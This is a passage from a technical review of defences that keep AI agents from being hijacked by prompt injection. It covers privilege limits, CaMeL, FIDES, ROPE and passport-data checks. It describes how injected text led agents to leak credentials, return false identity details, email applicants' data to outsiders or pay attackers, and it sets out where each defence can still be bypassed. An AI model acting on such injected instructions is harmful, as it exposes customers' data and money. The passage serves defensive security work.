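The limit works only if the model cannot choose the record. The software, not the model, should take the application number from the upload session and add it to every query. If the model supplied the number, an injection could make it look up other applicants' numbers one after another, and all 100,000 records would be accessible again.

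Limiting the agent to one record protects customers in a way that a lower attack success rate cannot. Suppose that 1 per cent of attacks succeed against an agent with full access, and that each success exposes all 100,000 records. Each attempt then exposes an average of 1,000 records. If the agent can read only one record, even an injection that works every time shows attackers only the information they submitted themselves.

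The remaining harm is a wrong result for that one applicant. An injection could make the extraction model return a false date of birth, or make a comparison model return a false match, and the bank might then open an account for an impostor. The permissions in the table allow both false outputs.

The bank also needs to know whether the applicant is already a customer. A function that returns only yes or no exposes no records, but each result reveals whether a particular person banks there. If a hijacked component could call the function freely, an attacker could use it to check a list of names. The application should call it once, using the details on the form, and keep the result from the models and the applicant.

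### A read-only promise

The database should enforce these limits itself. In another demonstration from TrendAI, a customer-support agent used a connector meant to give it read-only access to a database. Only the connector's code enforced this limit, and the agent's database account still had write permission. Text in a customer's support ticket led the agent to read stored login credentials and write them into a comment that the customer could open.

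If the account had lacked write permission, the database would have rejected the change despite any fault in the connector. But the agent could still have leaked the credentials if it had another way to send information out. The account therefore also needed to be blocked from reading the credentials, which are not needed to answer a support ticket.

### Dropping to the writer's privileges

The rule of thumb that David C passes on, that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote what it reads, would produce much the same limits. In *Conflux*, Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026) turn it into a formal rule. Their software keeps a list of everyone whose material has influenced an action and permits the action only if all of them have the right to take it. If A₁, A₂ and so on are the sets of actions open to each person, then

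permitted actions = A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

In their example, Ava asks an agent to update a customer's record with a status from a report that Ben wrote. If both are allowed to update customer records, the agent can go ahead. If Ben isn't, the software refuses the update, because he could otherwise change the record through the report. The software doesn't need to determine whether the report contains an injection.

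However, the software also refuses when Ben's report is honest. Reading text from another author can only shrink the set of actions the agent may take, so the order of work matters. An agent can send an email for Ava and then read a stranger's document, but if it reads the document first, it may lose the right to send the email. A developer can often avoid the problem by changing the order or by giving the document to a separate agent. Neither method helps when a single action needs material from two people and one of them has no right to take that action.

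Older computer systems faced the same trade-off between usefulness and security. Under a rule that Kenneth Biba described in 1977, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to that data's level of trust and can no longer change anything above that level. LOMAC, which later brought the idea to ordinary computers, also had to make this trade-off.

Applied strictly, the rule would stop a bank from opening any accounts, because every application depends on documents from someone who has no right to open an account. The bank would first have to define a narrower right, such as a person's right to have one account opened in their own name after outside checks have passed. The rule would then allow that action but still block a search of other customers' records.

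The software also needs an accurate record of who wrote each piece of text. If an employee copies a stranger's text into a new document and the system records only the employee as its author, the system won't apply the limits on the stranger's rights. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action exceeds the rights of anyone who influenced it, provided that the records of influence are accurate and every action passes through the monitor. In their AgentDojo runs, agents only read data, so they have not shown how the rule performs when an agent changes something, or how many useful tasks it would block.

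*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) proposes a looser rule, under which untrusted content may supply a detail of an authorised action but may not add an action. If a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice, a search result can provide the file's name but not a second recipient. At most 0.63 per cent of attacks succeeded in each of the four main tests, which used AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The system has to judge what text means and whether the user's request covers an action, and it can get either wrong. The rule therefore offers less certainty than the strict one, but it allows more useful work.

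### Guidance from six agencies

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies advised organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They describe a company that gives a purchasing agent access to its finances, email and contracts. The company reviews those permissions only when it first installs the agent. An attacker later takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent carried out each action.

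Their main recommendations on privilege are:

- Give each agent its own identity and only the permissions that its task requires, and do not let it change them.
- Issue credentials for high-impact actions only when the agent needs them, and withdraw extra rights when the task is finished.
- Check the agent's identity and permissions at every request, not just when it starts.
- Have the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide which actions need a person's approval.

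The agencies report no experiments, and most of this advice is long-standing security practice. Anderson's first requirement is that every request be checked, and Progent does this for tool calls. To show the danger of skipping these checks, the agencies give the example of a support agent that keeps using permissions granted at start-up. After an attacker takes over its scheduling component, the agent can still reach account functions that should have required a new check each time.

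Short-lived credentials work better against theft than against injection. A thief has little time to use a stolen credential, but an injected instruction can reach an agent while it holds a valid one for a payment it is about to make. A credential that works for only one payee and one amount would prevent the agent from sending the money elsewhere, if those details come from the approved order and not from the invoice the agent is reading.

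## Tests of designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

A bank can list the steps of a passport check in advance and give each one narrow permissions. Nobody can do this for an office assistant, because it gets a different request every time. Several research groups have instead had a model fix the steps before it reads any untrusted text. An injection then cannot add a step, although it may still change the values that the steps use.

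### Two models and a controller

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model has the tools and reads only what the user types. A quarantined model reads emails and web pages and has no tools. A controller, which is an ordinary program, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the work goes like this:

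1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it under the name VAR1.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller swaps the name for the email's text and sends it to the quarantined model.
3. The controller stores the summary as VAR2 and tells the privileged model only that it is ready.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

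The privileged model works with names that stand for the email and the summary, and never sees either text. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed list of categories, the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model.

Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also manipulate a summary to persuade the user to do something harmful.

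Researchers at Google DeepMind later found a further weakness. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with their example, in which a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The privileged model makes the right plan, but the quarantined model has to read the address from the notes, and anyone who can write in the notes may be able to make it return a different address. If that happens, the assistant still follows the plan but sends the document to the attacker.

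### CaMeL's program and tags

DeepMind's answer was CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It keeps the two models and also tracks where each value came from. For Bob's document, it works as follows:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python. It has not seen the notes.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. When it fetches the notes, it tags them with their source and with the people who may read them.
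3. The program asks the quarantined model for Bob's address. The interpreter tags the answer as coming from the notes.
4. The program gets the document's name in the same way and fetches the document, which has its own list of permitted readers.
5. Before the email goes out, the interpreter passes the tool's name, the values and their tags to a policy, a rule in code that returns "allow" or "deny", as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes.

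A policy might allow the email only if the recipient is allowed to read the document. It would let an email to Bob through and block one to an outsider, whatever the notes contained. The system can also ask the user about an unfamiliar address instead of blocking the email.

The split also improves privacy. The company that runs the planning model receives only the user's request, so a firm could keep its documents on its own computers and process them there with a smaller quarantined model.

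Someone still has to write the policies and keep them up to date. CaMeL's designers say they have not fully solved prompt injection, and they cite this work as one reason.

### The cost in lost tasks

CaMeL's designers reported that it solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended agent. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, object to such comparisons because the defended agent has to finish without any human approval, while the undefended one acts as if a person had approved everything it did. For a firm that would never let an undefended agent act alone, the gap between the two figures overstates the loss from using CaMeL.

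Other teams have measured much larger losses in task completion. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports an adapted run of CaMeL's published code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent solved only 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran the banking tasks with policies on, and CaMeL completed 18 of 48 runs with each of two models. With policies off, it completed roughly twice as many.

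Some of the loss occurs because the program must handle a tool's output before any planning model has seen it. The tool's description therefore has to specify the output's exact format. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) added those formats and used no policies, which isolates the loss caused by the planning method. On a benchmark in which several agents share professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the average loss was 13.4 points. Better models will probably continue to reduce this loss, but they cannot reduce the loss from tasks that a policy forbids.

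CaMeL also uses more computation. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, the median task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as with no defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) names three gaps in CaMeL's security: it trusts the user's first prompt, an attacker can manipulate its output, and it has side channels. A side channel reveals information through a system's behaviour, such as its timing, rather than the content of its messages. Garby and colleagues describe two such leaks. CaMeL's tags can miss information that a variable reveals by staying unchanged. CaMeL also reruns failed programs in a loop that the tags do not cover, so each refusal can reveal a little about a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it.

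### Steering a fixed program

CaMeL's planning provides control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill and colleagues define this as requiring an agent's tool calls to stay within a program that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data may still determine which branch of the program runs. If the program pays overdue invoices and files the rest, an injection could make an invoice look overdue, but it could not make the program delete the inbox.

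The protection depends on the program that the planning model writes. In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent must read a file and follow its instructions precisely. When Garby and colleagues tested CaMeL on this task, its planning model wrote a program that could call any tool named in the file. With policies off, attacks succeeded in two runs, even though the interpreter had followed the program exactly.

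Untrusted text can also end up choosing actions when agents call one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three CaMeL agents, one to coordinate, one to search a database of job applicants and one to send messages. Injected text from the database passed through the coordinator and reached the messaging agent as part of its instructions. The messaging agent then planned an extra email and sent the applicants' details to an outsider, even though each of the three agents had kept to its own program.

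Their remedy is to pass instructions and data between agents separately, with an interpreter that rejects any instruction containing a tool's output. They tested it on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, using 949 attacks on each of five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time with no defence, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The attacks were fixed, and none worked on GPT-5.5 even without a defence, so the absence of successful attacks is weak evidence of how the remedy would do against an adaptive attacker. Every attack that got past ordinary CaMeL had crossed between agents by the route the remedy closes, which is better evidence that the remedy works.

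### FIDES and its two labels

A program written in advance suits tasks whose steps are predictable. Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, lets the planning model choose its steps as it goes and keeps account of what it has read. Every piece of data has a trust label, either trusted or untrusted, and a secrecy label that lists who may read it. When software or a model combines two pieces of data, the result gets its labels by fixed rules:

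trust of result = trusted only if both inputs are trusted

readers of result = readers of first input ∩ readers of second input

Suppose Ana asks an agent to add a supplier's quote to her department's spending. The spending figure, £12,000, comes from a trusted ledger that Ana, Ben and Carla may read. The quote, £3,500, came in an outside email that Ana, Carla and the supplier may read. The total, £15,500, is untrusted because the quote is. Only Ana and Carla may read the total, because only they may read both figures.

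Before each tool call, FIDES checks these labels against the firm's rules. If the rules let the agent send data only to people allowed to read it, the agent can send the total to Carla but not to Ben, who isn't allowed to see the quote, or to the supplier, who isn't allowed to see the ledger. If the rules also require payments to depend only on trusted data, the agent cannot pay £15,500.

FIDES hides untrusted text behind names, as in Willison's design. The planning model can read the text behind a name, but everything it does afterward counts as untrusted. It can often avoid this by asking a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer. For example, it can ask whether any of three emails requests a meeting and allow only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and the names, and the planning model passes them to the calendar without reading them.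 A stranger could still add a bogus meeting to the calendar this way, but a yes or no can't contain an instruction to do anything else.

In AgentDojo tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off. With the rules on, none succeeded, after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark had misjudged. An ordinary agent that used the same rules without hiding any text also stopped every attack. So the rules stopped the attacks, and hiding the text mostly helped the agent complete more tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

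| Setting | Undefended | Rules only | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Travel is the exception because the rules allowed many travel tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, so the hidden text only hindered the agent. With o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

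The security score was perfect partly because Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing which fields attackers will use, and an injection in a field wrongly marked as trusted would pass the checks.

Choosing steps one at a time can also use many tokens. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs for agents that operate a computer. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the tokens of an undefended agent. The FIDES version added 29.6 times, because it sent the planning model the full history at every step.

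### Planning to need fewer approvals

A person can approve an action that FIDES blocks. But the planning model is not given the rules, so it may read an untrusted email needlessly and then need approval for everything that follows. Kolluri and colleagues built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES that gives the planning model the rules and the current labels and requires it to justify opening any hidden text.

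PRUDENTIA can also prompt the user to endorse a piece of text, which relabels the text as trusted. If an email contains a list of ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions.

With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks without any approvals, compared with 50.1 per cent for FIDES and 59.1 per cent for PRUDENTIA. With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA needed 19.2 approvals across all completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES, but it completed fewer tasks when approvals were unlimited (73.2 per cent, compared with 75.7 per cent).

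The study had no human participants. The researchers counted the approvals an agent would have needed and assumed that users would stop every harmful action, which Anthropic's professional testers mostly failed to do. Endorsement also makes each mistake more harmful. A user who carelessly endorses a poisoned email marks everything in it as trusted, and loses the chance to notice something odd when approving each action separately. Users may check requests more carefully when there are fewer of them, but nobody has tested whether that makes up for the greater harm from each mistake.

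### Six patterns and a document parser

An agent built for a single job can use something simpler than CaMeL or FIDES. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six patterns based on the principle that untrusted input, once an agent has read it, must not be able to trigger any consequential action:

- **Action selector:** the model picks from a list of ready-made actions and never sees their results.
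- **Plan-then-execute:** the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted.
- **Map-reduce:** a separate model with no harmful tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, and code or another model combines the answers.
- **Dual LLM:** Willison's privileged and quarantined models.
- **Code-then-execute:** the model writes a program first, as in CaMeL.
- **Context minimisation:** the software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply, so the prompt cannot distort the reply.

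They analyze ten applications without running attack tests, and they openly describe the remaining risks. The table shows the safest designs they discuss for each application.

| Application | Design | What an attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|
| File assistant | Map-reduce or dual LLM | Get a malicious file moved or copied to the wrong place |
| Database assistant | Plan-then-execute, with generated code sealed off | Attack through the question, or extract data through the analysis |
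| Email and calendar assistant | Dual LLM | Alter the text of a reply, or hide private data in it |
| Customer service chatbot | Action selector | Trigger the wrong action from the approved list |
| Booking assistant | Dual LLM or code-then-execute | Nothing specified, though a hotel could presumably still lie about itself |
| Product recommender | Map-reduce | Make one review praise its product in every category |
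| Résumé screener | Map-reduce, with dual LLM for summaries | Raise the attacker's own ranking or inflate their experience |
| Medicine leaflet chatbot | Context minimisation | Make the model leave out a relevant warning |
| Diagnosis chatbot | Context minimisation | Distort the summary of symptoms, unless it has a fixed format |
| Software engineering agent | Dual LLM with strict formats | Try to get an instruction through a formal description of code, which is unlikely to work |

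Map-reduce fits a document parser best because each document is a separate job. A model with no tools reads one passport and returns a date of birth, a document number, a nationality from a fixed list and a name. Ordinary code checks the formats, and a fresh copy of the model reads the next passport, so text in one passport cannot affect how the software treats another. The name field accepts free text, so the software should give any later model with tools a variable instead of the name.

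The parser shares the résumé screener's weakness, because an applicant can still trick the isolated model into reporting a false value.

### Passing only numbers and fixed choices

Willison's exception for fixed categories can be extended to other simple answers. In *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types*, Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) let the quarantined model send the privileged model whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list, but never free text. They argue that none of the permitted types can carry an instruction.

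One of their test agents shops online, where product reviews are useful but anyone can write them. The quarantined model gives each review one score for how strongly it supports the product and another for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. Suppose five reviews score 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4 out of 10, and an injection turns the 2 into a 10. The mean rises from 3 to 4.6, but the median is still 3. The method fails if an attacker controls most of the reviews, which is a real possibility for a product with only three.

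Attack success fell to zero for the shopping agent, a calendar scheduler and a bug-fixing agent. Jacob and colleagues report that the shopping agent and the scheduler stayed as useful as before. They do not claim this for the bug fixer, which can receive a bug's file, line number and type but cannot read the report that explains the bug.

A wrong account number or payment amount can still do damage, because both fit the permitted types. Using the median protects the shopping agent because many people review the same product, but a passport gives only one date of birth, so there are no other values to compare it with.

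### Tasks that change along the way

Many of AgentDojo's tasks let an agent plan its steps at the start. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses tasks in which the agent has to revise its plan as it learns more. Under attack, an undefended GPT-4o agent completed about half the tasks on either benchmark. Most defended agents also completed more than half on AgentDojo, but on AgentDyn every defence added to GPT-4o sharply reduced the number of tasks completed.

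In tests by Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's 60 tasks. Their own design leaves the plan open. The agent reads whatever it likes, injections included, and chooses its own steps, while separate software controls where the most sensitive values may come from:

1. Once for each set of tools, the developer lists the sensitive values, such as a payee or a recipient, with a default rule for where each may come from.
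2. For each task, a model called the router reads the user's request and other trusted information, and adjusts the rules. If the user says to send a summary back to Lily, Lily becomes an accepted source.
3. Ordinary code labels what the agent reads by origin, using evidence that an attacker cannot forge, such as an email's authenticated sender.
4. Before any call that changes something, ordinary code checks that each guarded value appears in an accepted source.

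With GPT-4o mini, ROPE completed 36.7 per cent of AgentDyn's tasks when there was no attack, and 0.3 per cent of attacks succeeded. The undefended agent completed 46.7 per cent, and 49.6 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. Progent, whose rules on individual calls had only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed on AgentDojo, completed only 6.7 per cent. Adaptive attacks made almost no difference to ROPE's results.

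The router in those tests was Claude Opus 4.8. With each of three cheaper models in its place, 1.6 to 5.8 per cent of attacks succeeded, because the cheaper routers relaxed more of the rules. When routers could tighten the default rules but not relax them, no attack succeeded with any router, but agents with the cheaper routers completed only 15 to 18 per cent of tasks.

ROPE's refusals can block legitimate requests. In one test with no attacker, a user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and follow its payment instructions. ROPE refused the payment because the payee's account number appeared only on the bill, which anyone might have altered. It would have refused an attacker's account number for the same reason. The user could have avoided the refusal by putting the account number in the request. Across both benchmarks, 96 of the 411 attack-free runs failed after a refusal, and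 in 83 of those 96, the correct value appeared only in text that an attacker could have written.

Ma and colleagues also classified all 51 fixed attacks that succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as a recommendation for the attacker's hotel. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a permitted recipient. In the remaining seven, the user had left a sensitive value entirely to text that an attacker could write.

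### What the proofs cover

CaMeL's designers did not prove a security theorem for it, and they call formalisation a "crucial direction" for further work. Other designs have proofs, but of different properties. One is LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. Garby and colleagues proved its guarantee for every program in the language and checked the proof by computer.

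| Design | Guarantee | Main assumptions | Not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Secret data does not flow directly into anything public | Labels are correct, and the model always gives the same output for the same input | What an observer can infer from timing or from which tools the agent calls |
| Separate channels for CaMeL agents | Tool calls follow a plan that trusted input determines | Each agent keeps to its own plan, and no tool output enters an instruction | Which planned branch runs, and with what values |
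| LLMbda | Data an observer may not see does not change the probabilities of what the observer does see | Labels are correct, and every sensitive tool checks them | Whether the program finishes, and data that the plan endorses |
| ROPE | Every value under a source rule appears in an accepted source, and rewording an injection does not change the decision on a given value | Origins are genuine, trusted records are clean, and the list of sensitive values is complete | Free text, and a wrong choice among accepted values |

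These guarantees don't depend on the model resisting injection. This is a major advantage over filters and training, whose success rates can fall sharply when an attacker adapts.

These designs also don't establish that a value is true. Garby and colleagues attacked an LLMbda agent 1,296 times on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and two attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The agent's plan endorsed the file because it could not use the file to make a payment otherwise. Without endorsement, the attack failed, but so did honest tasks that depended on a file. CaMeL's designers found the same case in their own tests and classified it as an attack that CaMeL is not meant to stop.

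A false value passes label and format checks because they cover its origin and form without testing whether it is true. Suppose injected text makes a passport parser return a birth year of 1988 when the passport shows 1998. The result is a valid date, and its label correctly names the applicant's passport as the source. The false approval in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund email passes for the same reason. The bank cannot refuse all untrusted data, so it has to compare the date with something the applicant did not write.

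## Fixed checks on identity data and on actions

A passport contains more than one copy of its holder's date of birth, and the government that issued it has another. If a model parsing the passport returns 1988 as the birth year of someone born in 1998, ordinary code can catch the error by comparing the result with another copy, whatever text caused the mistake. Such deterministic checks are narrow, so a bank that relies on one needs to know which errors it misses.

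### The passport check digit

Two lines of capital letters, digits and filler marks (<) run along the bottom of a passport's photo page. This machine-readable zone repeats most of the details printed above it, in a format set out in ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents*. (ICAO is the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets passport standards.) Several fields are followed by a check digit, which anyone can calculate from the characters in the field:

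1. Give each character a value. Digits keep their own value, the letters A to Z count from 10 to 35, and the filler counts as 0.
2. Multiply the values by 7, 3, 1, 7, 3, 1 and so on, from left to right.
3. Add the products, divide by 10 and keep the remainder.

The specimen passport in ICAO's *Specifications for Machine Readable Passports (MRPs) and other TD3 Size MRTDs* has the number L898902C3:

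| Character | L | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | C | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 21 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 12 | 3 |
| Weight | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Product | 147 | 24 | 9 | 56 | 27 | 0 | 14 | 36 | 3 |

The products add up to 316, which leaves a remainder of 6. The specimen's machine-readable zone does show L898902C36.

Check digits exist to catch misreadings. If software mistakes one digit for another, the remainder always changes, because 7, 3 and 1 share no factor with 10. A misread letter can go undetected, because two characters whose values differ by 10 or 20 give the same remainder. A G (16) misread as a 6 therefore passes. If software misread the specimen's L (21) as a 1, the sum would fall to 176 and the check digit would still be 6. A composite digit at the end of the line covers several fields, but it uses the same arithmetic and would miss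 the same errors. The name has no check digit, and the composite digit leaves out nationality and sex.

A forger can do the sum as easily as a bank can, so a correct digit is no evidence that a passport is genuine.

The check digit can still reveal that an injection has misled the model. For someone born on 12 August 1998, the zone contains 980812 and the check digit 8. The false date 880812 would need the digit 1, so the check fails if the model changes the year but copies the digit from the page. But if the model supplies both the date and the digit, it could return a false date with a matching digit. Conventional text-recognition software should therefore read the zone, so that code can compare the date there with the one the model returns.

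When software examines a photographed document, NIST requires it to compare the machine-readable zone with the printed details. An exact comparison would reject many honest people, because the zone drops apostrophes, cuts off names that need more than 39 characters, and may turn Ü into U, UE or UXX. Some governments have also issued genuine passports whose two dates of birth differ, according to ICAO. The code can allow for the known spelling rules and send any other mismatch to staff.

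### The signature on the chip

A digital signature is much harder to forge than a check digit. Only someone with a secret key can produce it, but anyone with the matching public key can verify it. More than 140 states and other bodies issue passports with a chip that contains signed data, and over a billion are in circulation, according to ICAO's *ePassport basics*. Verification works like this:

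1. A reader collects the holder's details from the chip, along with a signed list of hashes, which are short codes calculated from the data.
2. Software recalculates the hashes and compares them with the list. Changing a single letter of the name would produce a different hash.
3. It verifies the signature on the list with the certificate of the document signer, the system that signed that batch of passports.
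4. It verifies that certificate with the issuing state's own certificate, which the bank must already have from a source it trusts. It also checks that the state has not revoked the document signer's certificate.

If every step succeeds, the issuing state wrote the data and nobody has changed it since. The bank's code can then copy the name and dates straight from the chip, so no model has to read the page. An applicant could get an instruction into those fields only if a government issued a passport containing it.

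A valid signature does not prove that the chip is the original, because someone who copies all the data to another chip copies the signature too. Some passports have a further feature that detects copies, but ICAO's *ePassport validation roadmap tool system requirements* describes it as optional. The signature also can't show who is holding the passport, so the bank has to compare the applicant's face with the portrait on the chip. If a passport office recorded the wrong date of birth, the signature is still valid.

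The signatures may also weaken over time. *ICAO Doc 9303 & Post Quantum Cryptography (PQC)* (Hornek, 2026) identifies this check as the passport security protocol most vulnerable to quantum computers. ICAO is working on replacements, but passports signed today can remain valid for ten years.

### When the bank cannot verify a chip

A photograph of a passport contains no data from the chip, so a bank that accepts only uploaded images never receives the chip's digital signature. Some passports have no chip or a broken one. A forger might also break the chip on purpose so that its data can't be compared with the printed page.

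When a reader gets no chip response from a passport, ICAO advises border officers to check whether the passport should have a chip, either because it carries the chip symbol or because its country issues only passports with chips. If it should, they may want to examine it more closely. A bank's code can apply the same rule. It should record "no chip read" as a separate result and never treat it as a successful check.

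The bank may also lack the issuing state's certificate. ICAO runs a directory through which governments share certificates, and in March 2026 it covered 107 of ICAO's 193 member states, according to Biometric Update's *ICAO updates e-passport verification platform with advance biometrics sharing options*. ICAO planned a wider programme for September that would include private companies. By July the directory had 111 members. Biometric Update's *Nigeria achieves full ICAO PKD integration for its biometric passport* reports that some Nigerians had trouble getting their passports authenticated before their country added its certificates. A check may therefore fail because the bank lacks a certificate rather than because the passport is faulty, and the code should distinguish the two cases.

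### NIST's requirements for evidence

NIST requires an identity service to confirm that a document has the right format and complete information, shows no sign of forgery or tampering, has physical or digital security features, and contains accurate details where these are needed to judge its authenticity. The service can use trained staff, automated image analysis or a digital signature check. Only evidence signed by its issuer can reach NIST's highest grade, "superior".

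For image analysis, NIST allows a system to accept up to 10 per cent of fraudulent documents and to reject up to 10 per cent of genuine ones. The applicant must also photograph the document live during the session, which makes it harder to submit an edited file but would not stop someone from photographing a printed page with an instruction on it.

Many products do worse than that. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven document-checking systems on identity documents from Maryland and California, along with fraudulent ones. Five accepted too many forgeries to meet the department's threshold and four rejected too many genuine documents, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*. One system rejected over 97 per cent of genuine documents and accepted more than 10 per cent of the fraudulent ones.

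Incode, which advertises perfect detection in its own controlled test, also took part in the government's test. Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners* reports that Incode's system wrongly rejected only 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but accepted 13.79 per cent of fraudulent ones. The two results may concern different products, but the government's is the better guide because Incode did not choose the documents.

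Because images are weak evidence, comparing the data with outside records matters more. NIST requires the service to check every core attribute against an authoritative or credible source. These attributes normally include the name, date of birth, address and a government identifier such as a passport number. An authoritative source is the body that issued the evidence, or a service with direct access to its records. A credible source, such as a regulated credit agency, has data that it can trace to an authoritative source or has correlated across several sources.

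This comparison would catch the false birth year of 1988 if code sends the query and receives the reply. It would not catch an applicant who forges a page with a real person's details next to the applicant's own photograph, because the details would match the record and the photograph would match the applicant. Comparing the applicant's face with the portrait on the chip, or with one the issuer holds, would expose the forgery.

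NIST also requires services to prevent rejected applicants from working out which of their details matched. Otherwise, a criminal with stolen data that is partly wrong could correct it by applying repeatedly. A bank should therefore not tell rejected applicants which field failed.

### Checks on what the software does

The same kind of code can act as a reference monitor and block attempts to write a record or open an account. The limits below are examples.

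| Check | Rule | An error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Length and format | A passport number has at most nine characters, and the issuing office must be on a list | A wrong passport number of the right length |
| One record per upload | Each upload creates one record, in the applicant's own file | A single record with false contents |
| Required evidence | No approval until the document, record and face checks have all passed | A genuine passport used by the holder's lookalike sister |
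| Amount limit | A new account can send at most £1,000 a day | Fifty fraudulent accounts that each send £1,000 |

A format rule would have blocked the long text that TrendAI's passport agent wrote in the authority field, but it would not catch plausible errors. *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026), a paper on models that read text in images, gives the example of a 1,000-character financial document in which software misreads the amount 18,650 as 18,850. The page still scores 0.999 out of 1 for similarity to the original. Code can find the error by adding up the items that make up the total, but only if the document lists them.

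Limiting each upload to one record also prevents accidental duplicates. Software often repeats a request after a delay, and *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends that a retry for the same document never create a duplicate. A program can recognise the document by a hash of the file, but a second photograph of the same passport has a different hash. To catch it, the bank would need another rule that checks the passport number and issuing country.

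Only the program that runs a check should be able to record its result. If the model can write "face match: passed" in the applicant's file, an injection can satisfy the rule on required evidence without any comparison of faces taking place. The approval code should confirm that all the results belong to the same application and the same version of the passport data. Otherwise, someone could pass the checks with one document and then replace it.

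An amount limit caps the loss on each account but doesn't prevent the fraud. A second limit on the total that all new accounts can send would catch the fifty accounts in the table, but it would also delay honest customers on a busy day.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation* recommends that software send a case to review or quarantine if evidence for a critical field is missing, an arithmetic check fails, the type of document is unfamiliar or a check times out. If the software instead carried on as if the check had passed, an attacker could bypass it by making the record service time out. Sending these cases to review gives reviewers more work, so the bank also has to monitor the length of the queue. Many blurry photographs arriving at once could cause approval fatigue.

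### Whether a language model should read identity documents

Bulatov, whose company sells text-recognition software, wants language models kept away from applicants' raw documents. He argues that checking a document is verification, which must be predictable and auditable, and that a model's interpretation of text is neither. Simonchik of Incode, responding to the same demonstration, would instead keep AI in identity checks but separate the component that extracts data from anything that can act on it, and tightly restrict what the software may write.

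Both designs would stop the theft of other customers' records, but they differ in how well they protect the applicant's own record. A language model with no tools can still follow an instruction to return a false date of birth, while a conventional program can only copy the characters it recognises, correctly or not. Bulatov is right about this, and his commercial interest doesn't weaken the argument.

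Firms use language models mainly because documents vary. According to *Hybrid OCR-LLM Framework for Enterprise-Scale Document Information Extraction Under Copy-heavy Task* (2025), extraction rules written for one layout tend to break on another, while a language model can often handle a layout it has never seen. The same paper warns that generating text that software could simply copy wastes money and introduces random errors, with identity documents as its main example. The case for a model is stronger for long, varied documents in several languages, such as those that *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026) processes for KYC checks by combining text recognition with models that read images.

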